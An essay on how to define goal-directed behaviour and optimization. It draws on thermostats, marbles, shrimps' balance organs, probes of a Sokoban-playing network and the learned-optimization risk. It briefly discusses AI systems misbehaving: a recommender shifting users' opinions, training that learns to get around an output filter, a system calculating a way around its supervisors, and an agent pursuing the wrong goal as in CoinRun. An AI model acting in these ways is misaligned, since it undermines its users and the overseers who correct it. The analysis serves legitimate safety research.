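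These choices can affect judgements about safety. Some researchers were concerned that a system that recommends content to maximize actual clicks might push users towards extreme opinions that make their clicks easier to predict. They proposed that the system instead maximize the number of clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. A causal diagram seemed to show that such a system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build the user model from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to what they were shown, the records would change, which would change the predictions and then the recommendations. The system would therefore be adapting to how it influences people. An analyst who ignores how the engineers built the user model will miss this.

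### Frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. A frame includes a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions, a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

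Abel and colleagues take an example of a boundary problem from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person holds a stick, we can treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and the random-number generator it uses, or around only the network's last few layers. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' statement that their own results depend on the choice of variables.

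Their point about adaptation creates a further difficulty for the causal test. The test is whether a system would change its policy, but the modeller has to decide what counts as the policy. Suppose a language model is working on a programming task, and a command that used to copy files now deletes them. The model reads the error messages and stops using the command. If its policy is the way it handles files, the policy has changed, so the model passes the test. But if its policy is the fixed rule by which the network turns any text into a next word, only the text has changed, so the model fails.

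Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system. They propose looking instead at how a system processes information. Some systems only react to their present input, some also have memory, and some change their own rules of response because of their past activity. They argue that only the last kind can have agency.

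This classification also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" as systems without memory and "bang-bang" thermostats as systems with it, although "bang-bang" is engineers' term for on/off control. Either classification can be right. Suppose the heating comes on below 19 degrees, goes off above 21, and stays as it is in between. At 20 degrees, something has to store whether the heating is on. If the switch that stores this is part of the thermostat, the thermostat has memory. If it is part of the boiler, the thermostat only sends one signal below 19 degrees and another above 21, which requires no memory.

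A property can depend on the frame of reference and still be objective. Velocity is an example. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre a second in a train travelling at 30 metres a second moves at 1 metre a second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. These figures are consistent, because we can calculate either one from the other and the train's speed. Observers in all frames also agree about some things, such as whether two trains collide.

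Agency is partly like this. Whether the worker drinks less after the employer offers a bonus is a fact in every model that includes drinking, even if modellers disagree about what counts as the agent. We can also sometimes convert between frames. The gas loses as many bits as the demon's memory gains, and Kenton and colleagues can say which variable will take over a label if the modeller leaves out another variable. But nobody has a general method for doing this. Abel and colleagues concede that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a principle for choosing one, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might provide such a principle.

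Stating the frame therefore makes a single claim about agency testable, but it does not make two claims comparable. If one researcher tests a frozen network and another tests a network together with its training, we cannot tell from the results which network is more of an agent. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to explicit choices, such as what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and compares systems only when these choices match. This also prevents people from choosing a boundary after seeing which one gives the answer they want.

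A practical question often determines the choice of frame, which Abel and colleagues call arbitrary. Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks some of its model's outputs, and wants to know whether the model will learn to get around it. If the model is frozen and receives no information about what the filter blocks, it can't adapt to the filter. If the company continues to train the model and rewards it for outputs that pass, the training can adapt to the filter even though no single version of the model does. In that case, the company would get the wrong answer if it drew the boundary around the frozen model.

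## A thermostat and a one-step solver: requiring a goal represented inside the system

In 1976 Woodfield divided theories of purpose into two kinds. Externalist theories identify goal-directed behaviour by its outward form, whereas internalist theories also refer to processes inside the system. Braithwaite's account and Flint's definition are both externalist. Woodfield preferred an internalist theory. His central case is a person or animal that acts because it wants something and believes that the action will help bring it about. A machine can have a goal in an extended sense if some of its internal states play a role similar to that of wanting and believing.

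Frederick Adams (1979) combined an internal goal with feedback. On his account, a goal-directed system contains a state that represents the goal, receives information about its present condition, and corrects its behaviour according to the difference between that condition and the goal. Roger Faber defended a related view in 1986.

Requiring a system to represent its goal internally would deal with several counterexamples. A cat's brain can represent a mouse when no mouse is there, so the cat can have a goal at an empty hole. If the brain represents a mouse and not cream, that answers Scheffler's question about which one the cat is after, regardless of what it would do if someone brought a bowl of cream. A marble doesn't represent anything, so it would have no goal, however reliably it rolls to the bottom.

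Requiring the goal to be represented inside the system even distinguishes one impossible goal from another. The two programs that search in vain for fifth and seventh powers have the same empty target set, but one contains the exponent 5 and the other the exponent 7.

The cybernetic theorists had ruled out using an animal's intentions to determine its goal, or a designer's intentions to determine a machine's, though Tugby notes that both are tempting. Requiring the system to represent its goal seems more promising, since a device with no mind might represent something.

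### What it takes to represent a goal

Ehring and Nissen objected to these accounts, and one objection is that many simple goal-seeking systems don't seem to represent anything. The Watt governor, for example, has no part that corresponds to the speed it maintains in the way a thermostat's dial corresponds to a temperature. The engine's speed results from the weight of the arms, the length of the linkage and the shape of the valve. If the linkage represents the speed because a shorter linkage makes the engine settle at a different speed, then the shape of a bowl also represents the place where a marble settles in it. A representation requirement that excludes the marble therefore also excludes the governor, which Nagel considered a clear case of a goal-directed system.

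Adams's comparison between goal and present condition is an intermediate standard. A thermostat with a bending metal strip meets it. The dial moves an electrical contact, whose position is the setting. The strip's bend is the measurement, and the heating goes off when the strip and the contact separate. The marble run with a hinged flap fails the standard because, although the flap determines which cup the marble rolls into, nothing compares the marble's position with the flap's.

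This standard still excludes the governor, and probably Flint's tree. Flint thinks people look for a central intention in a tree because they imagine their own minds as having one. He leaves open whether optimization requires intentions. One reader replied that a tree presumably must model its surroundings to some extent.

The other objection is that "represents" may bring purpose back in without explaining it. Suppose the dial reads 20 on the faulty thermostat that holds a room at 35 degrees. If the contact represents the temperature at which the heating goes off, it represents 35 degrees, and the thermostat isn't failing at anything. If it represents 20 degrees, that is presumably because the makers intended the dial to mean this, and we have explained the thermostat's purpose by theirs. A representation of a goal also can't just be a state that occurs when the goal is present, because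 the cat's brain has to represent a mouse even when no mouse comes.

This is a serious objection for a philosopher who wants to define purpose in other terms. It matters less to an engineer who wants to know where a system will go, because it may be enough to find a part that determines the destination, even if the bowl has such a part too.

### Searching for a high score

Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a different internal requirement in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They worried that training might produce a neural network that is itself an optimizer, with an objective its developers did not intend. They defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer by this definition, because it runs no search.

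The simple thermostat is not an optimizer either, because it follows a fixed rule without comparing alternatives. Suppose the air outside is at 5°C and the room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. The thermostat supplies 1,500 watts when the room is at 20°C and 900 watts more for each degree below that, so at 19°C it supplies 2,400 watts.

A more elaborate thermostat could search for the best heater setting. Every ten minutes, it would predict the room's temperature ten minutes later for each setting from 0 to 5,000 watts, in steps of 1 watt, and choose the setting that brings the room closest to 20 degrees. Suppose that warming the room by one degree in ten minutes takes 1,000 watts on top of the heat being lost. At 19 degrees the room loses 1,400 watts, so the best setting is 2,400. At 18 degrees it loses 1,300 watts and has to warm by two degrees, so the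 best setting is 3,300. The simple thermostat supplies the same power as this one at every whole degree from 17 to 21.

Only the second thermostat, which searches, is an optimizer by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, although the two heat the room identically until conditions change. If the air outside falls to 0°C and both devices receive this information, the searching thermostat recalculates, supplies 2,000 watts at 20 degrees and keeps the room there. The simple one has no rule for using the information, and the room cools to 19.5 degrees. One good reason to care about internal search is that it can let a system find a new way to reach its objective when the old one no longer works.

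The requirement of an explicit objective is harder to defend. One commentator guessed that Hubinger and colleagues included it to exclude objectives made up afterwards to fit a system, which would make even a rock an optimizer. But the requirement also seems to exclude some ordinary optimization algorithms. The commentator's example is a line of code that replaces y with

y(1.5 − xy²/2).

If a computer repeats this line, y approaches 1/√x. With x = 4 and a first guess of 0.3, the next values are 0.396, 0.470, 0.497 and 0.49998, approaching 0.5. The process minimizes |x − 1/y²|, but the code doesn't contain this expression, and the computer never calculates it.

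The commentator suggested a looser requirement, that someone can work out the objective fairly directly from the mechanism, without simulating the whole process to see where it ends. The line of code meets this requirement, but so does the simple thermostat. Its extra heating, K(20 − T), is the downhill slope of the function K(T − 20)²/2, so its objective is easy to find. A marble also meets the requirement, because the force on it is the downhill slope of its energy. Under the looser wording, only the requirement of search can exclude the thermostat or the marble.

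Whether a thermostat searches depends on what counts as search. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, as an optimizer, but it can follow a slope without comparing alternatives, and a thermostat doesn't compare alternatives either. The best available distinction is that gradient descent changes numbers in a computer's memory, which it can revise before anyone uses them, while a thermostat changes the room. Alignment researchers call the first process selection and the second control.

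### A solver that takes one step

The function ax² + bx + c, with a greater than 0, has its lowest point at x = −b/(2a). A program can therefore find the minimum of 3x² − 12x + 7 by dividing 12 by 6, which gives x = 2. Flint's definition of optimization requires a system that moves towards its target over time, and one reader of Flint's essay objected that a program like this optimizes without doing so. Gradient descent can correct an altered estimate, but the one-step program has no estimates to alter. If someone changes the stored 12 to 18 just before the division, the program gives the answer 3, and no later step corrects it.

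Flint called this a fascinating case but asked why the dependence on time was an objection. He accepted that people ordinarily call such methods optimization, and that they do not recover from errors made partway through. He was interested in processes that do recover, even if "optimizing system" was not quite the right name for them. The objector answered that finding a function's highest value is a problem that does not involve time, so it would be surprising if a definition of optimization needed it. Another reader proposed calling the one-step program a "maximizer" and keeping "optimizer" for step-by-step improvement, which settles the terminology but leaves the one-step program outside the theory.

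Someone else tried to fit the program into Flint's definition. The memory cell for the answer can contain any number at the start and contains 2 at the end, so the system moves from a large set of states to a small one. If the program repeats its calculation in a loop, it also recovers when someone overwrites the answer. But a program that writes 2 into the cell without calculating anything behaves the same way. The objector pointed out that, by this argument, every deterministic program with an output is an optimizer, and the defender more or less agreed.

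We can separate the two programs by including the function in the configuration and letting the target set contain every state in which the answer equals −b/(2a). If someone changes b from −12 to −18 before a run, the solver gives 3 and the other program still gives 2. The solver shows what Sommerhoff called directive correlation, because the position of the minimum and the solver's answer both depend on the coefficients, they match in every case, and the answer for one position would be wrong for another. Sommerhoff's 1950 definition does not require continuous correction, so it fits the one-step solver better than Flint's does. However, it also fits any working calculator. A program that doubles a number n always finds the minimum of (x − 2n)², but few people would call doubling optimization.

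The definition that requires internal search also excludes the solver. The program stores the coefficients of its objective, so the objective is explicit enough, but it calculates the answer without searching. A program that tests a thousand values in parallel and keeps the best one does search, even though it never improves on an earlier estimate.

| System | Flint's definition | A represented goal guides the behaviour | Internal search for a high score |
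|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No | No |
| Simple thermostat with a dial | Yes | Yes, if the setting counts as a representation | No |
| Repeated line of code for 1/√x | Yes | Only if a formula can represent a goal implicitly | Only if step-by-step correction counts as search |
| One-step solver | Only in the sense that covers every program | Yes, through the coefficients | No |
| Parallel test of a thousand values | Only in the sense that covers every program | Yes | Yes |

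Excluding the solver seems a mistake for AI safety, because a system that could calculate the best way around its supervisors in one step would be at least as dangerous as one that had to search for it. The middle column avoids this mistake, but only by relying on the notion of representation that Ehring and Nissen questioned.

### Plans inside a trained network

Nobody writes a trained network's rules by hand, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it searches. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives a reason to expect that it often doesn't. A short program that searches for a good action can replace a long list of what to do in each case. But searching uses some of the network's fixed computation and memory, which it could use for a better set of rules instead, and training does not favour short programs nearly enough to make up for this. The searching thermostat,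 for instance, makes 5,001 predictions to find a number that the simple one gets with one multiplication. The argument applies only to search, and training might still favour control or other kinds of goal-directed behaviour.

It is less convincing for tasks that no simple set of rules handles well, such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull a box back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network trained on 250 million moves of Sokoban, on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets. The network is "model-free", meaning that its designers did not give it a model for predicting the results of its actions. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

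Bush and colleagues looked for two pieces of information about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". To read them, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a square's 32 numbers for each value. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to compute the agent's route by itself. The probes predicted the agent's later behaviour much better than probes given only the board. Adding the neighbouring squares' numbers hardly improved the predictions, which suggests that the network keeps the information about each square in that square's own numbers.

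Together, the values for all the squares form a plan, usually with connected routes from boxes to targets. The network appeared to extend several of these routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels it began with a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, the plans they read from the network became better predictions of what the agent later did.

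A network could contain this information without using it, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the information changed what the agent did. They designed levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and others in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's numbers for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to its numbers at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, and repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

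| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These figures are averages over five sets of weights. Results for random weights varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so an arbitrary disturbance sometimes sends the agent the long way round. The evidence is still strong for the agent's own route, and for the box's route in the third layer. It is weakest for the box's route in the first layer, where the probe weights succeeded in 56 per cent of cases and the random weights in 32 per cent.

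The ability to plan also developed along with these representations. Bush and colleagues examined the network every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. As the probes became more accurate, giving the network five idle steps at the start led it to solve a larger number of additional puzzles.

These experiments give "represents" a fairly definite meaning that does not depend on purpose. An observer can read a future route from the network's internal state, and changing that state makes the agent take a different route. This partly answers the second objection to representational accounts. The network also seems to meet part of the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, because it forms and revises possible routes. However, the evidence that it evaluates them comes mainly from examples of such revisions, and the experiments did not locate an objective it uses to score them.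 Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

### From a plan to a goal

An intervention counted as a success only if the agent still solved the puzzle, so the interventions changed the agent's route without changing its apparent goal. The plans do give some evidence about which of their parts are means. A complete plan pairs each box with one target, and four boxes can be paired with four targets in 24 ways. The network sometimes changed these pairings before carrying them out, which suggests that any of the 24 would have met the agent's goal.

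Internal evidence is also useful when a goal is out of reach. Bush and colleagues removed the agent from some levels, and the network still formed plans for the boxes, although nothing could push them. With no agent, there was no behaviour that could have revealed these plans. The case is a little like the cat waiting at the empty mousehole, except that here the researchers could inspect what the network represented.

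Such evidence still doesn't single out one goal. In ordinary Sokoban the targets never move, so "put the boxes on the targets" and "put the boxes where the targets were at the start" describe the same outcome in every level. Training a probe to detect either goal would use the same labelled examples and produce the same probe. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to detect goal-directedness in general, by comparing the internal states of networks trained with sparse and with dense feedback. But as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, such a method also cannot tell a goal from a more finely specified version of it.

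An experimenter could distinguish between the two Sokoban goals by moving a target halfway through a level and using the probes to read the agent's plan again. If the new plan led to the target's new position, that would be evidence against the second goal, even if the agent then got stuck and never delivered the box. The test would work only if the probes remained accurate in this unfamiliar situation.

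## A marble used as a balance organ: requiring value or a history

Bedau thinks that a marble in a bowl can come to serve a goal without any change in the way it rolls. After rejecting six conditions on a system's variables, he imagines a creature with a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ, which keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. He also imagines people who put a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how steady it is. The marble moves as it always did, but it now contributes to the creature's goal of staying upright or to a person's goal of measuring something. (Shrimps have a similar organ, a pair of small sacs in which grains of sand press on sensitive hairs and so register which way is down.)

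According to Bedau, an ordinary marble's behaviour has no beneficiary. A woodpecker's hunting feeds the woodpecker, and the governor on a steam engine helps the people who use the engine. Roughly, Bedau counts behaviour as good for a beneficiary if it promotes interests that the beneficiary has regardless of how much anyone else values the beneficiary. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant presumably has no attitude to water. A steady inflow sustains the vortex over a bath drain but isn't good for it, because a vortex has no interests.

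Benefiting from an outcome is different from having someone care about it. A person may care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl, but Bedau denies that this gives the marble a goal. Undiscovered animals probably have goals even though nobody is interested in them.

He offers value only as a necessary condition, and says the behaviour need not do any good as long as an appropriate person believed or intended that it would. This covers someone who takes a useless medicine, but not obviously animals that injure themselves under extreme stress, which Nahas mentions as a difficulty for theories that tie goals to survival. Such behaviour benefits nobody, and the animal presumably has no beliefs about its value.

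### Whether value is objective

If values exist only in the minds of observers, explaining goals by value seems to imply that goals exist only there too. Bedau replies that his theory links goals to value without settling what value is, so someone who thinks that observers project value onto the world can say the same of goals. He adds that the theory concerns what is good for a thing, not what is just or right, and that we can test by experiment whether water makes a plant healthier. He also says that philosophers no longer agree that facts and values are sharply distinct.

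The second reply is the most useful, because it points to something an observer could measure. But the observer first has to know which things have interests. Bedau says that plants do and that stones, specks of dust and solar systems don't, and that explaining the difference would take a theory of value. Without one, the dispute about which systems have goals becomes a dispute about which systems have interests.

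Explaining a thing's end by its good may also be circular, because philosophers since Aristotle have explained a thing's good by its natural function or end. Bedau answers that one can choose a different theory of value, and that the details of the two theories might not form a circle. He adds that even a circle could be informative, since people can grasp the idea of a goal without noticing that it involves value, and the idea of value without connecting it to natural functions. These answers may satisfy a philosopher who wants to know how the concepts are related, but they don't help someone who faces an unfamiliar machine and doesn't know its goals or what is good for it.

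### The creature moves differently too

A defender of the cybernetic accounts can reply that Bedau looked for the change in the wrong place. The marble moves as before, but the creature does not. Let θ be the angle by which the creature leans from the vertical, θ′ the rate at which the lean changes, and θ″ its acceleration. Without the organ, gravity makes any small lean grow, so that θ″ = aθ. Now suppose that the marble settles quickly, that the muscles push back in proportion to its distance from the centre of the bowl, and that the joints supply some friction. Then

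θ″ = (a − b)θ − cθ′,

where b is the strength of the muscles' correction and c the friction. If b is larger than a, the creature returns to upright after a push. If someone cuts the nerve from the organ, b drops to zero and the creature falls over. The organ has therefore given the creature an attractor that it did not have before.

Bedau anticipates part of this. He grants that his organ and his instrument belong to larger, more complex systems, but says they must, because a benefit needs a beneficiary. He argues that complexity alone is not enough for a goal, since a solar system with many planets, rings and comets could contain a simple equilibrium system without either needing to have a goal.

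That example shows only that a marble does not acquire a goal by being part of something complicated. The cybernetic reply is that the marble's position controls corrections that keep the creature upright, and nothing in the solar system has to play this role. A fairer test would keep the corrections and remove the benefit, as with a robot that balances on two wheels according to the equation above, on a planet where nobody will ever use it. Many people would still say that it was trying to stay upright. Bedau could answer that its makers intended the balancing to be useful, but not if a storm had happened to assemble the robot from scrap.

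The opposite case has a benefit but no corrections. A pebble that rolls into a hollow may keep the soil under it damp enough for moss to grow, but few people would say that the pebble rolled there for the sake of the moss. This shows that something has to connect the benefit to the behaviour. It does not refute Bedau, who never claimed that value was sufficient for purpose.

### Behaviour that occurs because of its results

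Historical accounts supply such a connection. The pebble did not roll into the hollow because moss would grow there, whereas a woodpecker pecks at bark partly because pecking has produced grubs in the past. The philosopher Larry Wright developed this idea in a 1973 article on functions, which, as Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, observed, changed the direction of the whole debate. Koons (1998) attributes the formula for goals both to Wright and to Charles Taylor, who is not the Richard Taylor who argued with Rosenblueth and Wiener. Behaviour B occurs for the sake of G just in case

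- B tends to bring about G, and
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The marble meets the first condition. It fails the second if that condition is read historically, because a marble that had never reached the bottom of anything would roll the same way.

Nahas distinguishes two readings of Wright's "because". On the first, it refers to ordinary causes, so past results explain why the behaviour exists now. On the second, the goal itself explains the behaviour, and that explanation can't be restated in terms of causes. Wright gives some support to the second reading, since he wrote that one can sometimes simply observe that behaviour is goal-directed. Only the first reading defines goals in other terms.

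The first reading has well-known counterexamples. A leaking gas hose may keep leaking because the gas knocks out anyone who comes to repair it. A stick in a river may stay in place because it creates a backwash that pins it there. In each case a result helps explain why the thing persists, but the hose does not leak in order to knock people out.

A stricter version requires natural selection. In the formula Buller gives, a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in evolutionary history, the trait was selected over alternatives because it had produced that effect. This excludes the hose, which had no competitors. But competition alone is not enough. Suppose a hundred sticks float down the river, and only the three whose shape makes a backwash stay in place. The river has sorted the sticks by what their shape does, but the three have not produced more sticks. The requirement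 of evolutionary history excludes them because evolution involves copying as well as sorting.

The historical account requires a different kind of history for machines. Engineers keep designs that have worked, and reinforcement learning does much the same for behaviour, so a supporter of the account can treat either process as equivalent to natural selection.

### A torpedo without a past

Suppose the storm assembles a homing torpedo instead of a robot, and the torpedo matches one of the navy's atom for atom. Both torpedoes correct their course in the same way and hit the ship. On a historical account, only the navy's torpedo has a goal. By Flint's definition, each torpedo forms an optimizing system with the ship and the sea, and the two systems have the same target set.

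A defender of the history requirement can accept this result. A perfect forgery of a banknote matches a real one in paper and ink but is not money, because of where it came from, and goals might depend on origins in the same way. But two systems could then behave identically in every possible circumstance although only one had a goal, so knowing which of two such torpedoes was approaching would not help a ship's crew predict what it would do.

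Staying upright is good for an accidental duplicate of a shrimp, so the duplicate can meet Bedau's condition. On the historical account, however, its balance organ has no function yet, although the same organ in its descendants would acquire one after some generations of selection. A forward-looking version of the Darwinian account, which Koons attributes to John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, avoids this result because it bases function on whether a trait tends to help its owner survive, not on whether it did so in the past. The duplicate's organ has a function on this version, but the torpedo still fails the test because hitting its target destroys it.

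A system's history can be good evidence even for someone who only wants predictions. If we cannot inspect a torpedo's circuits, knowing that engineers rejected every model that missed gives us a reason to expect this one to hit. Once we know exactly how the circuits work, the torpedo's history adds nothing to the prediction.

### Mistakes

Value and history each supply a standard that behaviour can fail to meet. In 1893 the physiologist Alois Kreidl gave shrimps iron filings to put in their balance organs in place of sand. When he held a magnet above them, they turned upside down. An observer who looked only for convergence would conclude that the shrimps had a new target, because the inverted position was now an attractor. The shrimps were in error on Bedau's account because being upright is good for them, and on a historical account because the organ exists as a result of having kept their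 ancestors upright.

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the possibility of such errors is what goal-directed processes have in common. Their account does not require intention or consciousness. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, detect injury only indirectly, by responding to a repeated sequence of three amino acids in collagen, a protein that a damaged blood vessel exposes. A fatty deposit in an artery can present the same sequence when there is no injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

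Hill and colleagues call such a sequence a marker, something that indicates the presence of whatever the behaviour is about. Markers explain how errors and deception are possible. For example, some harmful bacteria smell like food to bacteria-eating worms, which approach and risk infection. Markers are also useful. An animal stops eating partly because its stomach has stretched. Nutrients take hours to reach the body's tissues, so if it ate until they arrived, it would eat far too much.

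In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells, sometimes as persistently as it would attack an infection. Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy objected in 1984 that Nagel would have to call the destruction of those cells the goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents, and that the attack is misdirected because the immune system cannot tell markers on the body's cells from those of an infection. Flint's definition has the same problem as Nagel's. In type 1 diabetes, the body moves towards states in which few insulin-producing cells remain, and the definition gives no basis for calling this an error.

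The reply depends on knowing beforehand that fighting infection is the goal. Hill and colleagues start from survival goals, which they think nobody disputes, and judge a response by whether it is effective in its surroundings, so the same physical response can change from a mistake into a success. For example, a variant of the marker that made clotting less likely would normally be dangerous, but it could save lives if blocked arteries became the greater threat. Mistakes are thus good evidence that a process has a goal, but we need a standard from somewhere else to identify them.

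Survival alone does not supply that standard. Nahas reports Luca Corti's argument against deriving norms from the conditions of an organism's existence. Even if a system must behave in a certain way to continue existing, it does not follow that it *ought* to. A candle flame, for example, needs oxygen to keep burning, but it is not making a mistake if it goes out without it.

Nahas distinguishes systems by what they could have done. A mouse that walks past cheese in a bowl could have acted otherwise, so we can say that it should have, while a ball in the same bowl could only roll to the bottom. If determinism is true, the mouse could not have acted otherwise in exactly those circumstances. Nahas answers that the laws of nature still allow a mouse to have a different goal. But they also allow a thermostat to have a different setting, so this answer distinguishes the mouse from the ball but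 not from the thermostat.

### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby proposes that goal-directedness is an irreducible power, a standard that requires neither value nor a history. A power is directed at a particular result even if that result never occurs, just as a glass that never breaks still has the power to break. A goal-directed power would be one that a complex system can exercise from many starting points and despite obstacles. The accidental torpedo would have this power as much as the navy's torpedo does.

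Philosophers disagree about what this directedness is. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about something that does not exist. Others, including Tugby in earlier work, treat it as a relation between properties. Still others take it to be a basic state of being directed at an end. Tugby does not choose among these views here, and acknowledges that if the threshold for plasticity and persistence is low, most or even all powers might count as goal-directed. It is also unclear whether a system can have a power to do the impossible, such as finding two fifth powers that add up to a fifth power.

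The proposal has more trouble with powers that a system has lost than with powers that it has but never exercises. The faulty thermostat has the power to hold the room at 35 degrees and exercises it all day. One could say that the thermostat also has the power to hold the room at the 20 degrees on its dial, and that the fault blocks this power. That requires a reason to treat the fault as an obstacle and not as part of the thermostat, and the obvious reasons are that somebody wanted 20 degrees or that the makers designed the thermostat for 20.

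### Whether a theory of optimization needs a standard

Flint deliberately leaves intention out. *The ground of optimization* describes optimizing systems as things people discover rather than design, and says they deserve study because they could reshape the world. Dovetail wants a definition for a similar reason. According to *Defining optimization*, powerful AI is dangerous because it can strongly optimize its surroundings.

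A definition meant to identify dangerous processes should not require value. Suppose that mining machines build copies of themselves, and a copying error removes the instruction to stop. They cover a whole region, and if someone destroys half of them, the rest build replacements. Nobody intended this or benefits from it. Unless the machines have interests of their own, Bedau's condition implies that covering the region is not their goal, so a definition with that condition would exclude this dangerous process.

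Requiring a history would cause a different problem. The agent that learned to play CoinRun earned a reward only for reaching the coin, so on a historical account the coin was its goal and running past it was an error. The developers already knew what they had rewarded. They needed to find out where the agent would go once the coin was moved, and they could not learn that from its history of rewards.

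However, a theory without any standard gives no grounds for calling the thermostat faulty, as most people would. Flint's nearest equivalent to a malfunction is a system that leaves its basin of attraction and "dies". The thermostat has not left its basin, since it returns the room to 35 degrees after every disturbance. The same problem arises in the study of AI, where one of the main worries is a system that competently pursues the wrong outcome, because the definition identifies the outcome but gives no basis for calling it wrong.

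A modest addition would fill much of this gap. Let T be the target set, and let D be the set of states that some person wants. We can then distinguish three kinds of failure:

- T lies outside D, as with the thermostat that holds the room at 35 degrees.
- T lies inside D, but something has pushed the system out of its basin, as when a self-driving car bound for the right address slides into a ditch.
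- The system has no suitable T at all, as with the torpedo that over-corrects more and more.

This addition doesn't require D to be the system's own goal, so it avoids the disputes about interests and origins. It works well for machines, because their owners can specify D. A wild shrimp has no owner, so anyone who says that swimming upside down is a mistake for it has to get D from its interests or its ancestry, as Bedau and Wright do. Even for machines, the choice of D depends on whose wishes count. A navy and the crew of the ship it is attacking would disagree about whether a torpedo that misses has failed, even if they agreed about where it went.
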